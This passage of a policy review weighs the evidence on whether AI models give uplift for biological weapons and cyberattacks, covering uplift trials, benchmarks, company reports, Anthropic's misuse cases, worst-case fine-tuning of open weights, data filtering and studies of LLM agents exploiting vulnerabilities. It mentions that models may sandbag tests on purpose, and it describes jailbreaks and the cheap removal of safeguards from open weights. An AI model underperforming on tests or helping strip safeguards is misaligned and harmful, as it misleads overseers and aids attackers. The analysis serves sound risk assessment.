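Participants' skill in using models probably affected the results of both 2026 studies. One person from industry told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might gain little from a model but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use AI. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, although the models could interpret photographs. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study often scored below the models they were using. This suggests that people could get more from the same models, but Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier use predicted success at growing cells. To help, practice may have to teach people to ask better questions and recognise bad answers.

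Models can change during a trial. A cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while his team was preparing its study, and that the earlier version was no longer available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which sets out 33 guidelines for such trials, therefore recommends fixing the version of the model. Open weights make this easier, because researchers can keep a copy and run exactly the same model years later.

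Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as companies released them. GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. This was much like what an attacker would have experienced that summer, but the trial measured access to a changing set of products rather than the effect of any one model, and nobody could repeat it exactly.

The same guidelines advise researchers to report the size of an effect and its uncertainty instead of sorting results into significant and not significant. For the laboratory trial, that would mean emphasizing the interval from 0.74 to 2.62 over the p-value. The guidelines also say that a single study is evidence about one combination of people, tasks and models. Similarly, one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that failing to find uplift on one route to an attack does not rule it out on others.

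### Nothing comparable for the models of 2026

As of early November 2026, no published trial appears to have tested people in a laboratory with models released that year. In September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on studies by Hong and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues to compare physical and digital tasks. Both studies used models from 2025.

Rodriguez and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about newer models. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes found in the transcripts and cope much better with badly written questions. Both improvements should help novices in particular. They therefore suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but they studied the models' advice, not what new beginners would do with it. If 41 percent is a fair estimate of the success rate among people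 with a workable plan, more than half would still have failed at the cloning task.

On the same day in November, OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a test of 100 routine problems in interpreting raw laboratory data. The paper includes results for GPT-6 Astra, which the company had released two months earlier. The test examines AI agents, so it involves no novices or control group.

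The gap exists partly because trials are slow. Hong and colleagues published almost six months after their last session. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that nobody could run such a study for every new model. They proposed running a few large trials to find exactly where AI helps people, then building automated tests around those points. Researchers could run the tests on each new model, but they would first need to show that a better score means more novices succeed in the laboratory.

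## Do benchmark scores and company reports show a real threat?

Laboratory trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every model, so AI companies rely heavily on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that software can usually score. They publish the scores and their own judgement of the danger in reports that accompany new models. Critics doubt that a high score is strong evidence that a model would help someone make a weapon, and outsiders often can't check the company's judgement.

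### From a correct answer to a weapon

A high score on a biology benchmark shows that a model has expert knowledge. Concluding that the model would help someone make a weapon requires further assumptions, which the benchmark doesn't test. The person must want to make and release a weapon, be able to get materials and equipment, and have or acquire the manual skill to follow the model's advice. They must also get from a small sample to something they can produce, keep stable and release.

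*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its authors, who include Gopal and Helm-Burger from the hackathon study, answer the objection that materials are the real obstacle. They doubt that materials and equipment will stay hard to get, since laboratory automation, outsourcing and amateur biology are spreading. They add that some knowledge, such as of weaknesses in DNA order screening, helps people get materials. They also argue that knowledge of more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain.

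The point about screening is a good one because it means that information and materials are not entirely separate barriers. However, knowing about a worse agent raises expected damage only if the attacker has some chance of succeeding, since expected damage is the chance of success multiplied by the harm a successful attack would do.

That chance depends on who the attacker is. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which discusses how to judge risk from test results, covers only individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. It leaves anthrax and state programmes to separate analyses. A state laboratory already has equipment and trained staff, so information from a model might save it time. A lone beginner with the same information would still lack almost everything else needed.

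### What Peppin and colleagues found missing

Peppin and colleagues circulated *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* in December 2024 and presented it at an academic conference the following June. Three of the 13 authors, including the first and last, Aidan Peppin and Sara Hooker, worked for the AI developer Cohere. A fourth worked for Mistral AI. Both companies have released open-weight models, so restrictions could have hurt their business. The other nine authors worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They included Kapoor and Bommasani, who worked on the marginal-risk framework, but also Stephen Casper, who has argued that governments should not wait for strong evidence before requiring risk assessments.

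The paper examines two threat models, or accounts of how AI could contribute to an attack. In the first, a language model gives an attacker information and helps with planning. In the second, specialised AI tools trained on biological data help someone design a toxin or make a pathogen more harmful.

Peppin and colleagues listed four studies of language models, three of which included a comparison with the internet. Those three were the RAND and OpenAI experiments and Anthropic's test of Claude 3. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" but did not give the sample size or make clear whether the result was statistically significant. In the caption to their list, Peppin and colleagues claim that all three comparisons found a non-significant increase in risk. That is wrong for RAND, whose teams did slightly worse with a model, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it was right for Claude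 3.

Their more important complaint was that they knew of no experiment connecting access to information with the later steps of an attack. They wanted researchers to study the whole chain. They cited estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. One source is US Senate testimony by Kevin Esvelt, a co-author of the MIT class exercise. The testimony's title refers to agents "as lethal as nuclear devices". Both sides can use the figure, since it means that most people could not carry out an attack today, but also that a technology could multiply the number who can by giving the ability to a tiny fraction of everyone else.

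Peppin and colleagues thought the specialised tools were still too unreliable to be very dangerous. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not account for conditions such as temperature, and several studies had found its predictions less useful for drug design than structures measured in a laboratory. Data for training such tools are also scarce and expensive. They therefore expected progress to be slow and irregular, and the risk to come mainly from states and other sophisticated users. Yet in their own table of skills and resources, they rated the barrier as only "medium" for three of four types of pathogen.

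They concluded that AI-related biological harm was a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but warned readers not to take this as dismissing the risk. Later work has made parts of the paper out of date. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial has begun to address the gap between having information and doing the physical work. The claim that language models without specialised biological data were unlikely to present a risk has held up worst, since novices using general-purpose models outscored experts on some of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

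Developers have also become less confident that they can rule out danger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections against helping with weapons, as a precaution after its test scores improved. However, failing to rule out a danger does not show that it exists, and the laboratory trial found no significant increase in the number of novices who finished. The evidence therefore supports the call to study the whole chain more than it supports the reassurance about language models.

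### What a cheap test can rule out

SecureBio, whose staff helped write the 322-question virology test, has published the fullest defence of benchmarks, *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. It ranks them above theoretical argument and below laboratory trials, with real incidents as the most conclusive evidence. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, compared with millions for a trial large enough to be informative. Researchers can then run it on each new model for a fraction of that. SecureBio compares benchmarks to the test-tube studies that precede a drug's clinical trials.

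Its best argument is that benchmarks can rule out a danger. A model that clearly lacks a piece of knowledge can't provide it to anyone. A good score is less informative, because many models could answer the biology questions correctly without being much use to a beginner.

Suppose, for illustration, that one in five new models could give a beginner dangerous help, and that 95 percent of those models get a high score, but so do 60 percent of the harmless ones. A high score raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 percent to only 28 percent, while a low score cuts it to 3 percent.

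This works only if testers bring out the model's knowledge. SecureBio acknowledges that a determined user who gives a model extra tools or further training may get more from it than a standard test does. A model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform on purpose. If testers in the example got high scores from only 70 percent of the dangerous models, a model with a low score would still have a 16 percent chance of being dangerous. SecureBio accepts that a false reassurance about biological weapons could do far more harm than a false alarm.

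Scores can overstate a model's abilities if the answers leaked into its training data. SecureBio also concedes the critics' central point, that researchers poorly understand how benchmark scores relate to potential harm. But it objects that people who reject benchmarks altogether are demanding evidence that the field can't produce as fast as companies release models.

That is a fair reply to anyone who would ignore benchmarks. But the main strength of benchmarks is that a low score can help clear a model, and developers lose that evidence once the leading models outscore experts. They are left with high scores, which were always the weaker evidence. Like Romero-Severson and colleagues, SecureBio wants to build cheap tests around the findings of a few expensive trials, but someone still has to run those trials.

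Expert judgement can fill some of the gap, but it is slow too. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a September 2026 assessment of Anthropic's findings on chemical and biological risk, urged the company to enlist more experts. It also expressed concern that Anthropic had developed no new automated tests for its higher danger threshold since at least late May, and said the existing tests might not have shown everything the model could do.

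### Can a model put laboratory skill into words?

The dispute over hands-on skill is about whether people can acquire tacit knowledge only through practice, in which case a model that produces text can't supply it. Brent and McKelvey argue that what people call tacit knowledge is a set of separate abilities rather than a single thing, and that a model can explain many of them. They therefore want benchmarks that test whether a model can guide someone through each element of a successful project.

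*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, summarises Brent and McKelvey's main example. Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist, had no real scientific training but taught himself from online sources to carry out the difficult chemistry for a bomb. In his notes, he describes choosing between methods and repeatedly solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey argue that this work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses.

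The example is evidence that outsiders can sometimes learn technical work alone. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because Breivik succeeded with the internet of 2011 and no language model. If the comparison with virology holds, the example raises the estimate of what people could already do without AI, which is the baseline critics want to measure models against. It is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded, and does not show how many people tried something similar and failed.

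The University of Virginia post raises the question of whether AI lowers the barrier or "just makes the explicit parts of the workflow look deceptively easy", without rejecting the argument. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera stresses muscle memory and sense memory, which she thinks people learn from a mentor at the bench.

The most detailed criticism of this way of treating tacit knowledge comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, a specialist in biological weapons programmes rather than a laboratory biologist. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she objects to analysts who define tacit knowledge as a set of tips that a person could write down, though she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She accepts that some of it is like that, but argues that scientists also do things without noticing that matter to an experiment, and pass these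 habits on by working side by side. She adds that other tacit knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up.

Her main evidence is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists in Russia designed it and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff could not produce the weapon until some of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to local conditions took three more years. The effort took five years in total, and the final weapon differed from the original.

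This is strong evidence that written instructions may not be enough even for professionals. It is less clear how far it applies to a modern chatbot. A user can ask a model for help when something goes wrong, which was not possible with the Soviet protocols. The factory was also making weapons in quantity, while an individual might be trying to produce only a small amount of a contagious virus. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley anticipates the first point by arguing that a beginner can't recognise an error in the model's advice, and that even correct advice needs adapting to local water, equipment and reagents.

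Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the laboratory trial partly supports both camps, because novices failed at planning as well as at hands-on lab work. Brent and McKelvey would still need to show that novices could use the guidance a model puts into words.

### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

Secrecy makes the threat harder to judge. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, governments and companies withhold key evidence about attackers, the technical obstacles they face and the safety tests of AI models to prevent misuse, and testing is often too dangerous to do at all. If a company published its hardest test questions about biological weapons, for example, attackers could see what they needed to learn.

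*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by researchers from organisations including METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, notes that companies often leave basic methods out of their reports, and secrecy does not explain all of these omissions. Some companies claim that a model scores above humans without saying which humans. Some report only results from a model with its safeguards switched on, which can make it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test into an open-ended one for its o3 model, which probably improved the test, but readers need details of the change to interpret the score. Staff and outside testers also often work under intense time pressure before a release.

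STREAM, written in consultation with 23 experts, lists what a company should publish about each chemical or biological benchmark. The table gives the main requirements.

| Part of the report | What the company should disclose |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The ability and type of attack in question, an example question and answer, and the score that would establish or rule out a concern |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how the company checked their quality, and who or what graded the answers |
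| Getting the best from the model | The exact version, the safeguards active during the test, and the methods used to draw out its abilities |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how they did, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would prove it wrong, predictions for later models, time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

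If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company should give it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report. This is a practical answer to the argument between 1a3orn and the SecureBio employee over secret evidence, because readers who can't see the evidence would no longer have to rely on the company's word alone.

The standard covers reporting, not test quality, so a company could comply fully while using a benchmark that has little to do with weapons. Its first version applies only to benchmarks, with preliminary guidance for trials involving people. But a company must state what would prove its conclusion wrong and whether it registered those conditions in advance, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

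STREAM describes good reporting as especially important for open-weight models because a release is often irreversible. One advantage of open weights is that any researcher can download the model and rerun a public benchmark, but by then everyone else can download it too.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) offers a different kind of evidence. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed no private company had published such evidence before.

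| Subject of the research | What the user sought from Claude | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus, at a military institute | A grant application for work on making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu and its adaptation to mammals | Help over several weeks with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
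| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application, which Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour | Let it through, since the proposal aimed to weaken a virus |
| Venom toxins | A catalogue and design software, with the stated aim of finding medicines | Mostly did not intervene |
| Toxins and a viral protein | Computer redesign, and progress reports that kept the subjects vague | Mostly did not intervene |

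All five involved people in places where Anthropic does not offer its service. After a filter blocked the chikungunya request, Anthropic investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised its traffic as American. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

Anthropic did not claim that any of these working scientists intended harm, and said the cases were not evidence that Claude was making biological attacks imminent. It separately searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Two outside experts read the report before publication. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes one of them as saying that nobody knew whether the research was meant for weapons, though gain-of-function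 work (altering an organism to give it new or stronger properties) at a military institution was concerning. The other, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, thought the findings supported fears that bad actors were covertly trying to use advanced AI.

Some coverage confused the cases with laboratory-style tests of Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic used that phrase about evaluations. The cases show that people used Claude, but they show little about how much it helped. Anthropic estimated that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help. A virologist can write a grant application without Claude, only more slowly, and there was no comparison with what the researcher would have done without it.

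Unlike the novices in most uplift studies, the users had training and, in at least some cases, apparent access to laboratories and viruses, so the usual doubts about materials and skill hardly apply. It is unclear what they intended and whether Claude made a difference. Anthropic withheld the institutions' names, the countries and some biological details to protect people who may have done nothing wrong, so outsiders cannot check its account.

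All five cases involved a closed model, so they are not direct evidence about open weights. The chikungunya platform comes closest, because its developer arranged for more permissive models to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not name those models or say whether their weights were public. If they were, supporters of restrictions could argue that open models undermine the refusals of closed ones. Opponents could reply that the platform already had alternatives, so one more open model would add little. Judging between these arguments would require knowing how good the other models' answers were.

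Anthropic makes a more direct argument elsewhere in the report. It accuses several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, which release open-weight models, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. It says its own research found that this can help a model gain dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology, while Claude's safeguards do not carry over. This would be important for open weights if correct, but Anthropic gives no scores or description of the test, which are the sort of details a report should include under STREAM. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

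Evidence from an open model is easier to obtain but no easier to interpret. CBS News reported that Mindgard, an AI security company, spent a week getting past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6, which then offered to write a detailed plan for a biological attack. This shows that the refusals failed, but an offer to write a plan is not evidence that the plan would work or that a beginner could carry it out.

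CBS News also pointed out that Anthropic could find its five cases partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Some Claude customers, however, used a service that keeps no record of their conversations. Developers of open models usually have no conversation records to search, so the lack of a similar list for open models is not evidence that people misuse them either less or more.

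## How should a developer test a model that anyone can modify?

A developer that cannot monitor how people use its model after release has to learn what the model can do beforehand. It also needs to test modified versions, because other people can change the one it releases. In 2026 RAND tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost", according to Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open weights are "effectively meaningless". His description is fair for refusals and external filters, but too strong for keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo.

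Removing a safeguard does not by itself give anyone uplift, because the unlocked answers may add nothing to what a search engine provides. Guerra said that getting information from a model is one small step on a long pathway, and that the risk along the whole pathway is very hard to test. In August 2026, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* quoted her saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

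Cheap removal does settle which model a developer ought to test, namely the one an attacker could make from it.

### OpenAI builds the worst version itself

Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers argue that this overlooks how a determined attacker would modify the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they trained a copy, with access to a web browser, to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. This attacker is far more capable than the novice in most uplift studies because the researchers wanted to estimate the worst-case risk.

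One test required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the experts' score of about 20 percent. A developer that had tested only the released version would have reported a score of zero. However, even the modified version did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

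In one of its two comparisons, OpenAI tested the modified gpt-oss against the non-refusing version of o3. The modified gpt-oss was one point better on one of four biology tests and worse on the other three. The comparison mattered because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

OpenAI also compared the modified gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It scored about the same as the best of them on two tests, slightly higher on one and clearly higher on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the modified gpt-oss averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss posed a "minimal marginal risk" over existing open models, and says the results contributed to its decision to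 release the model.

OpenAI's threshold concerns what novices can do with a model, but no novices took part in the study, so the critics' usual objection applies here too. The study is good evidence about whether gpt-oss contained more knowledge than competing models, but not about how much any of them would help a novice.

### Which way the comparison leans

OpenAI compared the most dangerous version of gpt-oss it could make with ordinary versions of rival models, except for one product that combined web browsing with what appeared to be R1. It acknowledges that it did not train the rival models for harm or connect them to the same tools, and that it therefore underestimated their worst case.

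This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was. If the same training had raised R1's average on SecureBio's tests by 3 points, the gap of 3 to 5 points would have shrunk to between 0 and 2. The bias runs against OpenAI's conclusion, so correcting it would probably make the added risk look even smaller. A fairer comparison used the released gpt-oss without browsing, and on most of the tests OpenAI found another open model that scored about as well or better.

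The omission is less reassuring about the total risk, because if further training would have raised the rivals' scores, the models already public were more capable of harm than anyone had measured. OpenAI may also have underestimated how capable gpt-oss could become, since it used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and did not try adding back the hazardous documents it had filtered out. If gpt-oss had more room to improve than its rivals, the true gap could be wider than the one OpenAI found. Finding out which error was larger would require giving every model the same further training, which OpenAI said it did not have the capacity to do.

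### Four small steps

Even a fair comparison with the latest rival is open to the "slippery slope" objection, because each release raises the baseline for the next. The table shows four hypothetical releases, assuming that beginners with only the internet succeed at a laboratory task 20 percent of the time and that each new model raises the success rate by a tenth of its previous level. The last column gives the trial size needed, by the standard formula, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the total rise.

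| Best model available | Success rate | Rise over the previous row | Rise over internet only | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | | | |
| First release | 22.0% | 10% | 10% | about 6,500 |
| Second release | 24.2% | 10% | 21% | about 1,530 |
| Third release | 26.6% | 10% | 33% | about 640 |
| Fourth release | 29.3% | 10% | 46% | about 340 |

Each of the four releases raises an attacker's chance of success by only 10 percent over the release before it, but together they raise it by 46 percent (1.1⁴ = 1.46). After four more releases at the same pace, the chance would be more than double the original figure.

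The choice of baseline also affects whether a trial can detect a difference. Comparing any of these models with its predecessor would take about 4,500 to 6,500 people per group, while Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had only 153 people in total. Comparing the fourth model with the internet alone would take about 340 per group, which is expensive but conceivable. A developer that tests only against the latest rival will therefore almost always get a null result, regardless of how the total effect relative to the internet alone is changing.

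OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns that a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels without any one of them making a clear jump, so developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The paper's comparison with o3 addressed absolute risk, because o3 was below a fixed threshold. Its comparison with rival open models has no fixed threshold. A company repeating that comparison in late 2026 would have to include Moonshot's Kimi K3, so a much more capable model than gpt-oss could pass.

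The obvious remedy is to use one fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI, and to state in advance how much total uplift would be too much. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls for standards with clear thresholds for open release, along with stronger safeguards and more resilient societies. Setting the threshold is the hard part because nobody has established how a test score or success rate translates into the chance of an attack.

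Developers can reasonably reply that if the company behind the fourth model in the table withholds it, attackers can still use the third, and their success rate falls from 29.3 percent to 26.6. If an equally good model is already public, withholding the new one achieves nothing, and ordinary users lose its benefits. This argument seems right for a single company deciding about a single model.

The argument is weaker against a rule that binds every developer. A rule adopted before the first release and obeyed everywhere would prevent the whole rise from 20 to 29.3 percent, while one adopted after the third release could prevent only the last 2.7 points. A common rule therefore does the most good early, when there is the least evidence for it, and it does little at any time if developers in other countries ignore it.

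The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* makes the broader comparison between a world in which models that can give amateurs significant help with biological weapons are openly available and one in which they stay closed behind good safeguards. Its author guesses that open release would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small increase in the chance of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid-19. The author calls the figure quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are. The estimate also assumes that the models can give amateurs this help, which is what uplift trials are supposed to measure.

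The author still declined to campaign against releasing such models, believing that they help outside researchers work on larger dangers from AI and that this benefit probably outweighs the deaths. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the most capable open models. Someone can therefore accept a very high estimate of the harm and still oppose a ban. Better uplift studies would sway only those who oppose a ban because they think the harm is small.

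### How few developers test this way

OpenAI's approach has not become normal practice. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, proposed evaluation methods that reflect the particular risks of open models, then checked how developers had evaluated 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

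The reviewers used their own criteria, so developers did poorly partly because they had not followed advice that nobody had yet published. The result also measures how models were tested, and an untested model may be harmless. But Casper and colleagues found much the same gap by a simpler measure, though Casper also worked on the RAND review. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported training it to be harmful, as a test, before release. Other developers may have run such tests privately without publishing anything for policymakers and critics to examine.

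Casper and colleagues add that the lack of common tests rewards superficial safeguards. A developer can add refusals that look good in a report but disappear soon after release. Even a conscientious developer has no agreed procedure to follow, because people can modify a model in many ways, and a defence that withstands one may fail against another. Researchers who design tamper-resistant training often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other teams have attacked the same kinds of defence, the best have lasted only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

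Casper and colleagues also suggest releasing a model in stages. The developer first offers it through its own service or to a limited group, watches for unexpected uses, and then publishes the weights. This would provide some of the usage records that open models otherwise lack, while the developer can still decide not to publish. It would not detect attackers who wait for the weights before misusing the model.

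### Leaving the knowledge out

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard that stays with the weights. The strongest evidence for it in language models comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and others. They trained models from scratch on data that excluded text about biology that could be used to cause harm. The filtering did not affect the models' general abilities, and their scores on a proxy test for weapons knowledge stayed low after up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning.

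Other filters have achieved less. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that Anthropic's filter removed a third of a model's advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge. OpenAI reused an existing filter for gpt-oss and roughly halved several of its biology datasets. It found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not reduced in this way. This is a weak test of filtering, since a model can still learn a great deal from half of a very large dataset. Casper and colleagues think that the details of a filter matter and that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a narrow topic.

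A filter also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information. Casper and colleagues note that a model from *Deep Ignorance* could still answer questions about biological threats when given a paper or textbook containing the answer. This is less useful to a novice who doesn't know which paper to look for, but models increasingly search for sources themselves.

The newest evidence concerns protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, a team that included several researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* in October 2026. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data, and used the unfiltered models as the baseline.

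Filtering worked selectively. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. For viral proteins, the largest unfiltered model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest, while filtered models gained only 0.071 over the same range. For other proteins, filtering made almost no difference to the gain. The filter's effect on viral proteins therefore increased with model size, which is encouraging because larger models usually raise more concern.

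The loss varied considerably between virus families. Most of it was in retroviruses, the only family for which the researchers could be confident that filtering had reduced performance on this test. They found almost no loss for the family that includes influenza, the subject of the 2023 hackathon. A developer that reported only the average could mislead readers about which viruses its filter covered.

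Further training on the filtered-out sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might become a more serious obstacle in much bigger models, but Maiwald and colleagues could not test that. They trained only one copy of each model, and they stress that they measured capability with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

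They also estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Other defences survive only several hundred steps, but even 10,000 may take one person just an evening. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) had already reported a similar weakness in Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA. Its developers had left out viruses that infect humans, but Wei and colleagues recovered a filtered ability in under an hour on a single processor.

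The value of an $80 obstacle depends on who faces it. It would not delay a state laboratory. A lone beginner might lack the skill to retrain a model or find the right data, and *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* guesses that filtering could cut the risk to a half or a third. But the beginner doesn't have to do the retraining, because once one skilled person has restored the missing ability and posted the result, anyone can download it, as people already do with models stripped of their refusals.

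Maiwald and colleagues also suggest controlling access to the data. Their models needed examples from a virus family to predict its proteins well, and did not readily generalize from other families. Withholding the data could therefore keep a filter effective for longer. This might work for sequences that nobody has published yet, but most of the relevant ones are already public.

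## Is the evidence on cyberattacks stronger?

### Fifteen known flaws

The argument about cyberattacks, like the one about biology, began with a striking result and a critic who asked what the model added to information already on the internet. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could break into software without human help. They built an agent, a program that lets a model use tools such as a web browser and a command line and choose its own next step. They had it attack isolated copies of 15 systems with "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly known security flaws that a system's owner has not yet fixed.

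When given a description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87 percent) in at least one of five attempts, and succeeded in 40 percent of all attempts. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one. GPT-3.5, two free security scanners and eight open-weight models, including Llama-2-70B, exploited none. This was poor evidence for restricting open weights, because the only model that exploited any of the flaws was closed.

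Ten days later, the security researcher Chris Rohlf published a rebuttal, *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Rohlf, 2024). He had already criticised the same team's work on hacking websites in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*. Rohlf reported finding public exploits (code or steps that take advantage of a flaw) for 11 of the flaws. Most of these exploits were only a few lines long. Since the agent could search the web, he thought it had probably found and applied them. That would be useful automation, but it would not show that GPT-4 could work out an attack.

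Rohlf also thought that 15 flaws were too few, given that researchers report thousands every year, and that the result was misleading because the team chose flaws it could easily reproduce. Nobody could check his suspicion about the exploits, because Fang and colleagues had not published their code or the model's outputs. They withheld the prompt for ethical reasons but offered to share it on request. Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, whom Gregory (2024) interviewed, wondered whether the agent had worked without human intervention.

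Rohlf's best point is about web search, and Fang and colleagues could have tested it by running the same agent without search. But Rohlf did not show that the agent had copied anything. His own test, in which GPT-4 failed when it had only the description, covered a single flaw. The open models had the same tools and failed every time, so GPT-4 must have contributed something, if only the ability to find an exploit and use it correctly. That ability would be useful to an attacker even if the exploit was not original.

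The missing comparison matters more for the paper's claim about cost. Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful attack cost $8.80 with GPT-4 and $25 with a human expert. They assumed that the expert earned $50 an hour and needed half an hour, but they did not time anyone. At that wage, GPT-4 is cheaper only if the expert needs more than about 11 minutes, and someone who can copy a few lines from a public web page may need less.

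Fang and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Rohlf directly. A later paper from the same group, whose abstract Schneier reproduced in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, acknowledged that agents still did poorly on flaws they had not been told about, but reported that teams of agents could exploit such flaws. This new experiment did not settle what had happened in the earlier one.

### Meta's test with 62 employees

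Meta published a study with human participants in July 2024, on the day it released Llama 3 405B, its largest open-weight model at the time. For the study, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical jobs but no security expertise. Each volunteer spent an hour on a practice attack with search engines but no language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama's help.

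With Llama, the novices completed 22 percent more stages of the attack and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6 percent fewer stages. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished an attack in either session.

The study had a baseline, which the hackathon on pandemic viruses lacked, but it was not a randomised trial. Everyone worked without Llama first, so what they learned in the first hour could have helped them in the second. Some volunteers were also short of time in the second session because the study overlapped with their meetings. Wan and colleagues list both problems, which they could have balanced out by having a random half of the volunteers start with Llama.

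They also call the uplift "negligible", even though they say their study could detect only large effects. A true gain of 22 percent for novices would not be negligible, but the study was too small and its results too variable to tell such a gain from chance. Some readers of the first controlled studies in biology made the same mistake.

Meta also tested whether Llama could attack a computer on its own. In 85 runs of a simulated ransomware attack, it never managed to exploit the target. The researchers did not fine-tune the model or give it a more elaborate agent, so this was not a worst-case test. But Meta released its automated tests, so outsiders could check and repeat the work, which Rohlf could not do with the GPT-4 study.

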